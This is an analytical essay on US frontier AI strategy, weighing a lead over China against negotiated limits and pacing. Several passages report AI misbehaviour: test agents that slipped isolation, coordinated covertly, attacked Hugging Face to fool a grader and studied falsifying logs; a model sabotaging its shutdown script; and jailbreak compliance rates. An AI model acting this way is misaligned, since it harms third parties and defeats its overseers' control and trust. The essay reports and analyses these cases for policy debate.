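# Building a lead or negotiating limits: the choice in US frontier AI strategy

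## What the choice is and how it arose

Successive US governments have tried to stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). A growing number of researchers, and lately some heads of AI companies, think that staying ahead will not be enough, and that the US should also, or instead, agree with China to hold the technology back. The two camps have many of the same worries. The most capable AI systems may help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, they may shift the balance of military power, and the companies that build them cannot yet guarantee that they will follow instructions. The camps disagree about whether a government can respond more usefully by making sure that the best systems are American or by making sure that nobody, including Americans, builds certain systems too soon.

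### Basic terms

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time and the work of building its successors. The frontier moves quickly. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that set off calls for a pause in 2023, is now far behind it.

Developers train such models by running vast amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips, mostly in data centres. They call this processing power compute, and measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Compute matters to both camps because a government can stop chips at a border or count them in a building, which it cannot do with ideas. The American advantage is also clearest in compute. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that four US technology companies planned to spend $650 billion this year. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese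 AI developers, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

A country's lead in AI is the time, usually given in months, that another country would need to match its best AI. Estimates vary. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, told Ryan Hass (2026) in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* that the lead is three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asks. The size of the lead also depends on what one measures. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the democracies' lead in compute, which it considers substantial, from their lead in model quality.

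Unilateral measures are steps a country can take without its rival's consent. The main ones here are export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to other countries), tighter security at AI laboratories, and faster building of data centres. A limit agreement is a treaty or looser arrangement between states, including the rival, that caps or forbids some frontier development. It might forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOP, or it might only slow development, which people in the debate call pacing.

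Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told a UN Security Council debate in September 2025 that AI agreements would need new verification technology, as nuclear agreements had, because countries may not trust each other. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

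### Where the two courses collide and where they combine

A limit binds the leader as well as the follower. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both promise not to train models above a certain size. American companies reach the ceiling first and have to wait. Chinese companies reach it six months later, and the American lead is gone in everything the agreement covers. That is a serious loss for a government that regards the lead as its main protection. The size of the loss depends on the kind of limit, however. If both sides only slow down, the gap need not close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the United States would not lose its lead under coordinated pacing.

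Pursuing a lead can also make limits harder to negotiate. Chip controls work by keeping a rival short of compute, and the rival resents it. At the same Security Council debate, China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, objected to "artificially imposed technological barriers" and to "high fences around a small yard", the Biden administration's own image for its controls. Ma did not make their removal a condition for talking about limits. But after years under these controls, China's government has some reason to suspect that an American proposal to cap training runs is another attempt to hold it back. Verifying limits may also mean letting foreign inspectors into data centres, which conflicts with keeping foreigners out for security.

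The US can build a lead and also negotiate limits. A country that is a year ahead can hold a model back for months of testing without falling behind. It can also bargain, because it has chips to sell and the other side values its restraint. In a 2026 report summarized in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends a longer US lead to gain time for managing risks and leverage in negotiations. But American diplomats cannot trade any part of the lead that American companies have already used for testing.

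Most people in the debate hold one of four positions:

- The United States should widen its lead by every unilateral means and accept no limit on its own development.
- The United States should build up a lead and then spend it, slowing its own frontier work so that safety research can catch up.
- Governments should sign a treaty that halts development at a set limit, before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains.
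- The United States should go on competing with China while making narrow agreements with it about particular dangers that both governments fear.

### US policy from 2022 to 2025

Chip controls came before any serious talk of limits on AI, and the officials who wrote them were concerned about dangers other than losing control of it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the controls on 7 October in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors. Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned plants making chips beyond certain thresholds would face a "presumption of denial", and Americans would need a licence to help such plants. Officials cited weapons, military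 planning, surveillance and other human rights abuses as reasons for the rules. One official added that China wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out the doctrine behind the rules three weeks earlier. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered on 16 September, he rejected the old "sliding scale" approach, under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that Commerce officials cited the phrase when they briefed the public on the controls in October. Sullivan was talking about chips, and he did not think that a maximal lead ruled out diplomacy. He later told the podcast host Nathan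 Labenz that the administration's plan for its second half had been to "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively so that it did not become a conflict.

The call for a pause arose separately from the chip rules, which did not address the risk of AI escaping human control. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter has gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. They did not name China or any other country, or explain how anyone would verify a pause abroad. The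 leading companies continued training their models.

President Trump made the race explicit. In January 2025 he rescinded Biden's order on AI safety and signed one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. It opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which it compares to the space race. Much of the plan is domestic, calling for fewer regulations, quicker permits for data centres and more electricity. Abroad, the White House wanted to deny adversaries advanced compute. It proposed to explore features that would reveal a chip's location, to extend controls from chipmaking machines to their component sub-systems, and to press allies to match American rules, with tariffs for those that refused. It criticised international bodies, whose efforts it found too often burdensome,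 vague, or open to the influence of Chinese companies.

The White House acknowledged that frontier models might soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and it instructed federal agencies to test for them. Its reasoning makes the lead itself a safety measure, because if America is ahead, the risks in American models are likely to show what adversaries will have before long.

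Chan, who also took part in the discussion with Hass, thinks that describing US and Chinese AI development as a race oversimplifies it. He says Chinese policymakers care less about being first to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental work a person can, than about using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. If he is right, China is only partly competing in the race that the United States is trying hard to win.

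At the Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected global rules for AI. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", he said. According to the United Nations transcript, he listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that stand in the way of progress. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he repeated the rejection in New Delhi the following February. Both times he was objecting to control by international bureaucracies. In New York he also praised "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", a phrase that could fit a bilateral agreement. By 2026 Washington had a dialogue on AI with Beijing.

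### What changed in 2026

For three years, most support for limits came from campaigners and some researchers. Two things brought the idea into the mainstream in the summer of 2026.

AI began to do a good deal of the work of making better AI. Amodei wrote in September that this was the main reason progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. A model that can write code and run experiments shortens the work on the next model, which is better at the same job and shortens the following round further. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and Amodei fears that, left unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

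The loop makes both courses look more urgent. Safety researchers get less time with each generation of models before the next one replaces it, which is an argument for slowing down. But a few months' lead may also be worth much more than it used to be if the leader's AI spends those months improving its own successors, which is an argument for speeding up. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. This is a smaller request than asking for an immediate slowdown.

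The other event was an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a long task by running programs on a computer. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data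 for other developers, though nobody had told them to.

Some of the test tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for a way to fool the program that marked their work. They divided up the research, and some risked failing their own task to learn something useful for the group. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the marking worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task, and they also studied how to falsify records of their actions. OpenAI's version of the test never included the check they were trying to beat.

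OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, about a week after the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and admits that one of the company's teams noticed early signs in late May, but that the people who handled a related security problem in July did not learn of their significance.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and had the right to redact material, though the investigators reported no important undisclosed redactions. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. The episode is still good evidence that agents can organise themselves, at scale, toward something their makers did not want, though it shows little about how OpenAI's public products behave, because those have stronger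 safeguards than the models involved. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries about a later swarm with the same inclinations and greater abilities, which he thinks could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to 12 months, a forecast that METR did not test.

The agents belonged to one of the leading companies in the leading country, and no foreign rival was involved, so a longer American lead would not have prevented the incident. But OpenAI also did not need anyone's consent, at home or abroad, to respond. It isolated its test systems more strictly, put more computing power into monitoring, and delayed some of its most advanced training. It cannot make others take the same care on its own, however, and it expects many outside models, including open-source ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

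The summer made people in the industry more willing to talk about slowing down. OpenAI now speaks of "pacing capabilities when needed". Amodei went further and called for a slowdown in September, though he still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and he likens the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so he thinks that studying them for even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

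## The case for widening the lead and refusing limits

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown ten days after Amodei published his. Speaking to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that American government documents would now call the technology "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he also told the delegates that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, could not find an official transcript. The outlets that transcribed the speech differ on minor wording but agree on all the remarks reported here.

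Trump said he would not "stifle growth" in something that was going to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He likened people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change, whom he accused of predicting that everyone would be dead in 12 years. But he also said that "we have to be careful", according to Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026). He promised that the United States would watch AI closely through its Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He apparently wants American law, not an international body, to deal with whatever goes wrong.

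Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles both AI policy and economic relations with China, had been making a similar case for months. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. He added that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, regards the contest as "a moral race" as well as an economic and military one, according to an article on his website (Office of Senator Jim Banks 2026, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*).

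Politicians seldom spell out their reasoning for refusing limits. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) spelled it out in July in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar there, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Together, the politicians and the two researchers make five arguments.

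### Lasting power for whoever is first

1. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a power over the others that they cannot later undo.
2. If the United States does not get there first, China will.
3. Americans would be much worse off if China held that power than if their own country did.
4. So the United States should accept nothing that makes it less likely to be first.

Recursive self-improvement makes the first premise more plausible than it used to be, because it might turn a short lead into a permanent one. Banks's "moral race" is a version of the third premise.

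Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gives a more concrete example. If an American model can find holes in software six days before any Chinese model can, Americans have six days to fix them. If China is six days ahead, it has six days to exploit them. The example is realistic. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, covering every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. But the advantage Mast describes lasts only six days and then has to be won again, so it is a reason to stay ahead continuously rather than evidence that anyone can win permanently. Trump obscures this difference by using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, which has no final stage that a country could reach first.

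Even when "winning" refers strictly to superintelligence, it assumes that the winner can control what it has built, which no company can yet guarantee. The Chinese government can also make the same argument for its own lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values winning at 1, losing at 0, and a world in which nobody builds superintelligence for now at 0.6. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 0.8 to it and it should refuse a limit, while China, with a 20% chance, should want one. Now add a one-in-three chance that the winner loses control of what it builds, an outcome also valued at 0. Racing is then worth about 0.53 to the United States, and both countries do better with the limit, provided that both keep it. The case for refusing a limit therefore depends on confidence both that the United States would win and that it could control what it built,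 and doubt about either makes the case much weaker.

### Measures that need no rival's consent

1. The United States needs protection soon, and it cannot count on China to agree to anything.
2. It can cut off China's supply of chips, guard its own laboratories and build data centres on its own authority.
3. So it should rely on those measures and leave treaties alone.

Dodge and Hochberg think that the adversaries' intentions are settled and that the United States can influence only their capabilities. They want strict export controls for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea on everything that goes into AI: chips, cloud access to chips, software, intellectual property, the movement of skilled people, and chips that have already left the country. They think even the Trump administration is soft. They complain that its AI Action Plan mentions China only twice, and they dismiss its 2026 defence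 strategy's claim that a "decent peace" with China is possible.

A major advantage of such measures is speed. The Commerce Department did not need Beijing's consent to issue the 2022 chip rules, while a treaty might take years to negotiate. But Washington still needs help from allied countries, which hold part of the supply chain, so Dodge and Hochberg rely on "focused pressure on U.S. allies". They also acknowledge that the controls leak. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of AI servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services, which let them avoid importing hardware. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should enforce its controls much harder, a reasonable but limited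 recommendation.

They also cite estimates that these chokepoints have a "half-life" of five to ten years. If the term has its usual meaning, three-quarters of the power to deny China the technology would be gone after a decade on the shorter estimate. Export controls would therefore give the United States time, but the two researchers do not say what it should do with that time except stay ahead.

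A government can also restrain its own companies without a treaty. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and Dodge and Hochberg note that the company withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release as a result. The department was apparently worried that users could persuade the models to ignore their safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg object to the restriction, pointing out that no leading model could pass a test for this weakness. Such restraint also holds back only Americans, which is their main complaint about treaties.

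In June, Bessent gave a further reason for wanting a lead, saying that China is willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". He may well be right, but this is a reason to build a lead and then negotiate, because a rival's willingness to discuss limits is of no use to someone who refuses all of them.

### Unequal compliance

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China has "a strong preference" for international arms control on AI, partly because Beijing intends to cheat.

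1. American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty.
2. The Chinese Communist Party stands above China's courts, and its members would make sure that Chinese laboratories did not obey.
3. A country that secretly breaks a limit gains on a country that keeps it.
4. So a treaty that binds both countries on paper would hold back only the United States.

As evidence, Dodge and Hochberg say that China has taken the benefits of trade agreements, such as access to markets where courts enforce the rules, while protecting its own market from the same rules. They see the same pattern in Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and in Soviet arms control. They also cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool to do 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Roughly four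 of the intrusions succeeded. Less than four months before the disclosure, China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Dodge and Hochberg treat the contrast as a sign of bad faith. The campaign shows that China will use AI to spy, but it broke no agreement about AI, and governments that sign arms treaties still spy on each other.

Unequal compliance is a real problem, and a treaty that left each country to police itself would be foolish. But a country gains from cheating only while the other side does not notice, so the argument supports inspection at least as strongly as it supports refusing limits. American inspectors can count chips in a Chinese data centre whether or not Chinese judges are independent. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections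 and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal, Roll Call reported. American compliance is also less automatic than the opening premise suggests, because the courts can enforce a treaty only while the country belongs to it, and Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement on climate change.

Dodge and Hochberg call verifying limits on AI "almost impossible against an adversary regime". In a single day, one model can do a lawyer's paperwork, write fraudulent emails and help biologists design proteins, and an inspector would see the same equipment whichever task it was doing. They argue that treating AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap is a "category error", because countries are competing over industrial inputs such as chips, electricity and engineers.

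This is a strong objection to agreements about how countries use AI. It is weaker against a cap on the size of training runs, because the largest runs need vast numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Dodge and Hochberg deny that inspectors could check even those inputs, yet they want Washington to control them all over the world, including chips already abroad. If American officials can trace a smuggled chip, inspectors with access to the building should be able to count a declared one, and if officials can't trace it, the policy of denial would be hard to enforce too. The tasks differ, though, since a customs officer can stop a chip before it leaves, while an inspector has to find it afterwards, possibly in a building China has not declared.

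Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the paper on verification and chokepoints, which they edited. The passage on Beijing's motives is outside that part. Readers can judge the reasoning on its merits whoever wrote it, but should not take the half-life figures as Dodge and Hochberg's own research.

### What the follower gains from a freeze

Their other reason is that China is behind.

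1. China trails the United States in frontier models and in the hardware to run them.
2. A freeze stops the leader where it stands and lets the follower climb to the same ceiling.
3. The United States should not give away an advantage for nothing.
4. So it should refuse a freeze.

Dodge and Hochberg add that China would try to speed up while everyone else slowed down. This assumes China would cheat, which is a separate concern from China catching up under a freeze. If both countries observe the freeze, China catches up at the limit but cannot overtake the United States. It gets ahead only if it cheats and the United States does not respond.

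The follower does gain from a fixed ceiling, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants one. But a country that gains from an agreement has reason to sign it and to preserve it. If China drew level under a freeze and the United States caught it cheating, American companies would resume development with more compute than their Chinese rivals, and China would lose what it had gained. Beijing's two supposed motives, to benefit from a freeze and to cheat on it, therefore conflict. Whether cheating would be worth the risk depends on how likely detection is and how quickly American companies could restart. The United States also need not give its advantage away "for nothing". Because it would be giving up more, it could ask for more in return, such as intrusive inspections, or pacing in place of a fixed ceiling.

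Beijing also may not want a freeze. The July 2025 Chinese plan that Dodge and Hochberg describe covers cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, which would help a follower but would not cap development. When American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry pushed back and warned against "fear-mongering" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Later that month, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither China nor the United States joined them (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). If Beijing saw a freeze as an easy way to catch up, it would presumably have been keener. This evidence weakens the claim that arms control is a Chinese trap, but it offers little encouragement to people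 who hope for a treaty.

### Growth and defence

The last argument would apply even if China were perfectly honest.

1. More capable AI will bring very large economic gains, and countries need it to defend themselves against attackers who use AI.
2. A limit on development delays or forgoes both.
3. So a limit has a high and certain cost, which its uncertain benefits do not justify.

Trump's remark about the industrial revolution is the economic argument for a lead, and Dodge and Hochberg add a security argument when they write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". The Mythos episode partly supports them. Anthropic gave a chosen group of defenders access to the model first so they could work on the security holes it had found. If a treaty had forbidden the model, those holes would still have existed, and a criminal or a government outside the treaty might eventually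 have found them by other means.

The benefits lost to a limit depend on what it forbids. A cap on the largest new training runs would still let hospitals and factories use existing models. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, says that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. A cap on training would still delay some benefits, and a patient waiting for a drug may be harmed as much by the delay as by being refused the drug.

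A limit that both countries follow also holds back attackers' models and gives engineers more time to fix software before the next model finds more flaws. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that Anthropic delayed the offensive capability but did not contain it. The defensive argument is therefore good against a limit that binds only Americans or leaves out important developers, but much weaker against one that covers all the leading developers.

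The administration has accepted some measures that might slow AI development. Trump postponed an executive order on AI earlier in 2026 because, he said, he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later he signed a similar one, which asked companies to share advanced models with the government before release. Companies also find restraint hard. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in the week or so after their chiefs called for pacing. Critics of limits can fairly question how long a promise to hold back would last, though supporters can answer that this is why such a promise needs enforcement.

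### Three separate grounds for refusal

People may oppose limits because they distrust China, distrust international bodies, or do not believe the dangers are real. Speakers often combine these reasons. In a few minutes at the UN, Trump boasted of the lead over China, condemned a "globalist scheme" and mocked people who warn about AI. But someone can hold any one of the three views without the others, and different evidence should change each of them.

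A person who objects to international bodies can still accept an agreement that does not create one. The Trump administration has been acting on this distinction. Two days after the UN speech, Xi Jinping came to Washington, where he and Trump agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. In November Bessent said that the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Neither measure is a limit, and ChinaTechNews (2026), in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, reported that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Still, he rejected global control and negotiated with China in the same week. For someone who objects to international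 bodies, the most important terms of an agreement are whether it sets up an organisation with authority over American companies and who would run it.

Distrust of China is harder to change. Dodge and Hochberg write that China will join an arms control framework only to the extent that its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. If so, even China's agreement to limits would be a sign that it is seeking an advantage, while a refusal would show that it is racing, and nothing its diplomats say could count in its favour. Evidence that does not rest on trust could help settle the matter, such as trials of whether inspectors can detect a hidden training run. If a serious incident occurs at a Chinese laboratory, the new alert channel will also provide a small test of whether Beijing reports it promptly.

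The behaviour of AI systems should settle whether the dangers are real. In September Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. He compared the threat to climate change, but Borenstein (2026) explains in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the 2018 UN report Trump had in mind said the world was 12 years from a particular threshold of warming, not that everyone would die. Even a failed climate forecast would reveal nothing about whether AI agents follow instructions. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence on that question, and several years in which more capable models stopped doing such things would be too. Bessent takes a milder view than Trump. In October he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business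 Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

Stronger evidence of danger would not necessarily persuade everyone who refuses limits, because some of them already accept that AI is dangerous. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg admit that the setting was contrived, but they conclude that such systems are developing "a mind of their own" and that controlling their spread is "incredibly important". They still recommend going "as quickly as possible", and they do not explain how building such systems sooner would make them easier for Americans to control.

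## The case for spending the lead on safety

Dario Amodei agrees with the Trump administration that the United States should stay ahead of China. He supports export controls, and in September he endorsed Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. But he and many others at the leading AI companies see a lead as time the country can use. If the United States is ahead when its models become dangerous, it can slow down for a while to study them without falling behind.

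### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the main AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They warned that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development across the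 whole frontier.

Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. The AI blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprinted the text with a count of signatories by company. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by then, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The letter is good evidence that many senior people in the industry are worried, but weaker evidence that they would accept any particular slowdown. The signatories asked only for the means to slow down, so people could sign even if they disagreed about when to use them.

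### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September and proposed to begin. By pacing he does not mean that companies should stop training models. They should take enough time over each one to align it (make it reliably do what they intend) and to safeguard it, and outsiders should confirm that they have. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body, such as METR, the same sort of access that its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
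- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, since competitors that agree to hold back may break antitrust law, so the companies would need help from governments.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify that those governments comply.

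Each step deals with a different problem. Evaluators can confirm that one company is being careful, and their reports could later help other parties verify an agreement. But a careful company may still be overtaken by a less careful American competitor. Coordination among democracies would restrain that competitor but not Chinese developers. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei therefore thinks the democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because if the democracies slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead. He expects that Chinese developers would then run the risks American companies had been trying to avoid. If they avoided disaster, they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

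*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by that night Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Altman had said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In his reply, quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. On 23 September, the day after Trump rejected global control of AI at the United Nations, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for global cooperation at a session of the Security Council, ABC News reported.

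Competitors rarely agree this much, but agreeing that the industry should slow down commits a company to very little until somebody says by how much. The only concrete promise was to admit evaluators.

### How much time a lead provides

Amodei's limit implies that if the leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of its normal pace, while the rival carries on as before, the rival catches up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months. Each month the rival makes one month's progress and the leader makes only *s*, so the gap shrinks by 1 − *s* months.

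Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead of a rival that progresses at the same pace. If the leader slows to a fraction *s* of that pace, the rival draws level after *L*/(1 − *s*) months, during which the leader makes *sL*/(1 − *s*) months' worth of progress. The difference is the time the leader gains for safety work, and it is always *L*. For example, if the leader is six months ahead and slows to half its pace, the rival draws level after 12 months. The leader makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains six months. If it stops altogether, it also gains six months, but all at once.

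The leader can choose when to spend its lead, but spending it gradually doesn't make it longer. Amodei thinks the timing matters a great deal because researchers will learn far more from a month with today's models than they would have from a month in 2023. A government may also want to keep part of its lead. If it has a six-month lead and insists on finishing two months ahead, it can spend only four months.

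The leader gains more time if the rival depends on it. Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories stay close partly through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. Suppose that half of the rival's normal progress comes from copying, and that this half slows in proportion to the leader. If the leader goes at half pace, the rival goes at three-quarters. The gap then shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month, and the leader gains 12 months instead of six. In general, if a share *c* of the rival's progress comes from copying, the leader gains *L*/(1 − *c*) months, so a rival that could only copy would never catch up.

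Preventing the copying would be better still for the leader. If the rival could not replace the progress it got from copying, it would move at half its old pace whatever the leader did, and the leader could move at half pace indefinitely without losing ground. But the rival might speed up, perhaps because its own AI starts to do more of its research. A leader at half pace would gain only three months against a rival moving at one and a half times its normal speed.

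| Rival's behaviour | Pace of a leader six months ahead | Months until parity | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | Stopped | 6 | 6 |
| Normal pace | Half | 12 | 6 |
| Normal pace | Nine-tenths | 60 | 6 |
| Half of progress copied from the leader | Half | 24 | 12 |
| One and a half times normal pace | Half | 6 | 3 |

All this assumes that the leader knows how far ahead it is. If Washington halves its pace of development believing it has a six-month lead, but the lead is really three months, a rival moving at normal pace will catch up in six months rather than the 12 Washington expected. A sensible government would slow down for less time than its best estimate of the lead allows.

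Leavy (2026) states the objection in the headline of *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. It is fair in one respect, because the United States will no longer have a lead once it has spent it. If researchers have not made the models safe by the time China catches up, the United States must either speed up again or persuade China to slow down too, with less to bargain with than it had at the start.

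### Lengthening the lead first

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work. A six-month lead is too short for that unless China depends heavily on copying, so his plan needs a longer one. His company had already explained how it hoped to get it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls, disrupts distillation and speeds up the adoption of AI in democracies, which then set the rules for the technology. In the other, it does not act, and Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead, partly by using American chips. Anthropic thinks prompt action might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

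It also argues that a close race is bad for safety in itself. Companies with a rival just behind them feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic considers Chinese developers less careful than American ones. As of last year, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason to prefer that American companies lead, but it does not show that a larger lead would make them more careful.

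A lead of 12 to 24 months would closely match the year or two that Amodei wants, but it may come too late. Anthropic hopes for a commanding lead by 2028, whereas Amodei feared in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. If both timelines are right, the United States will have to do much of its slowing down with the lead it has now.

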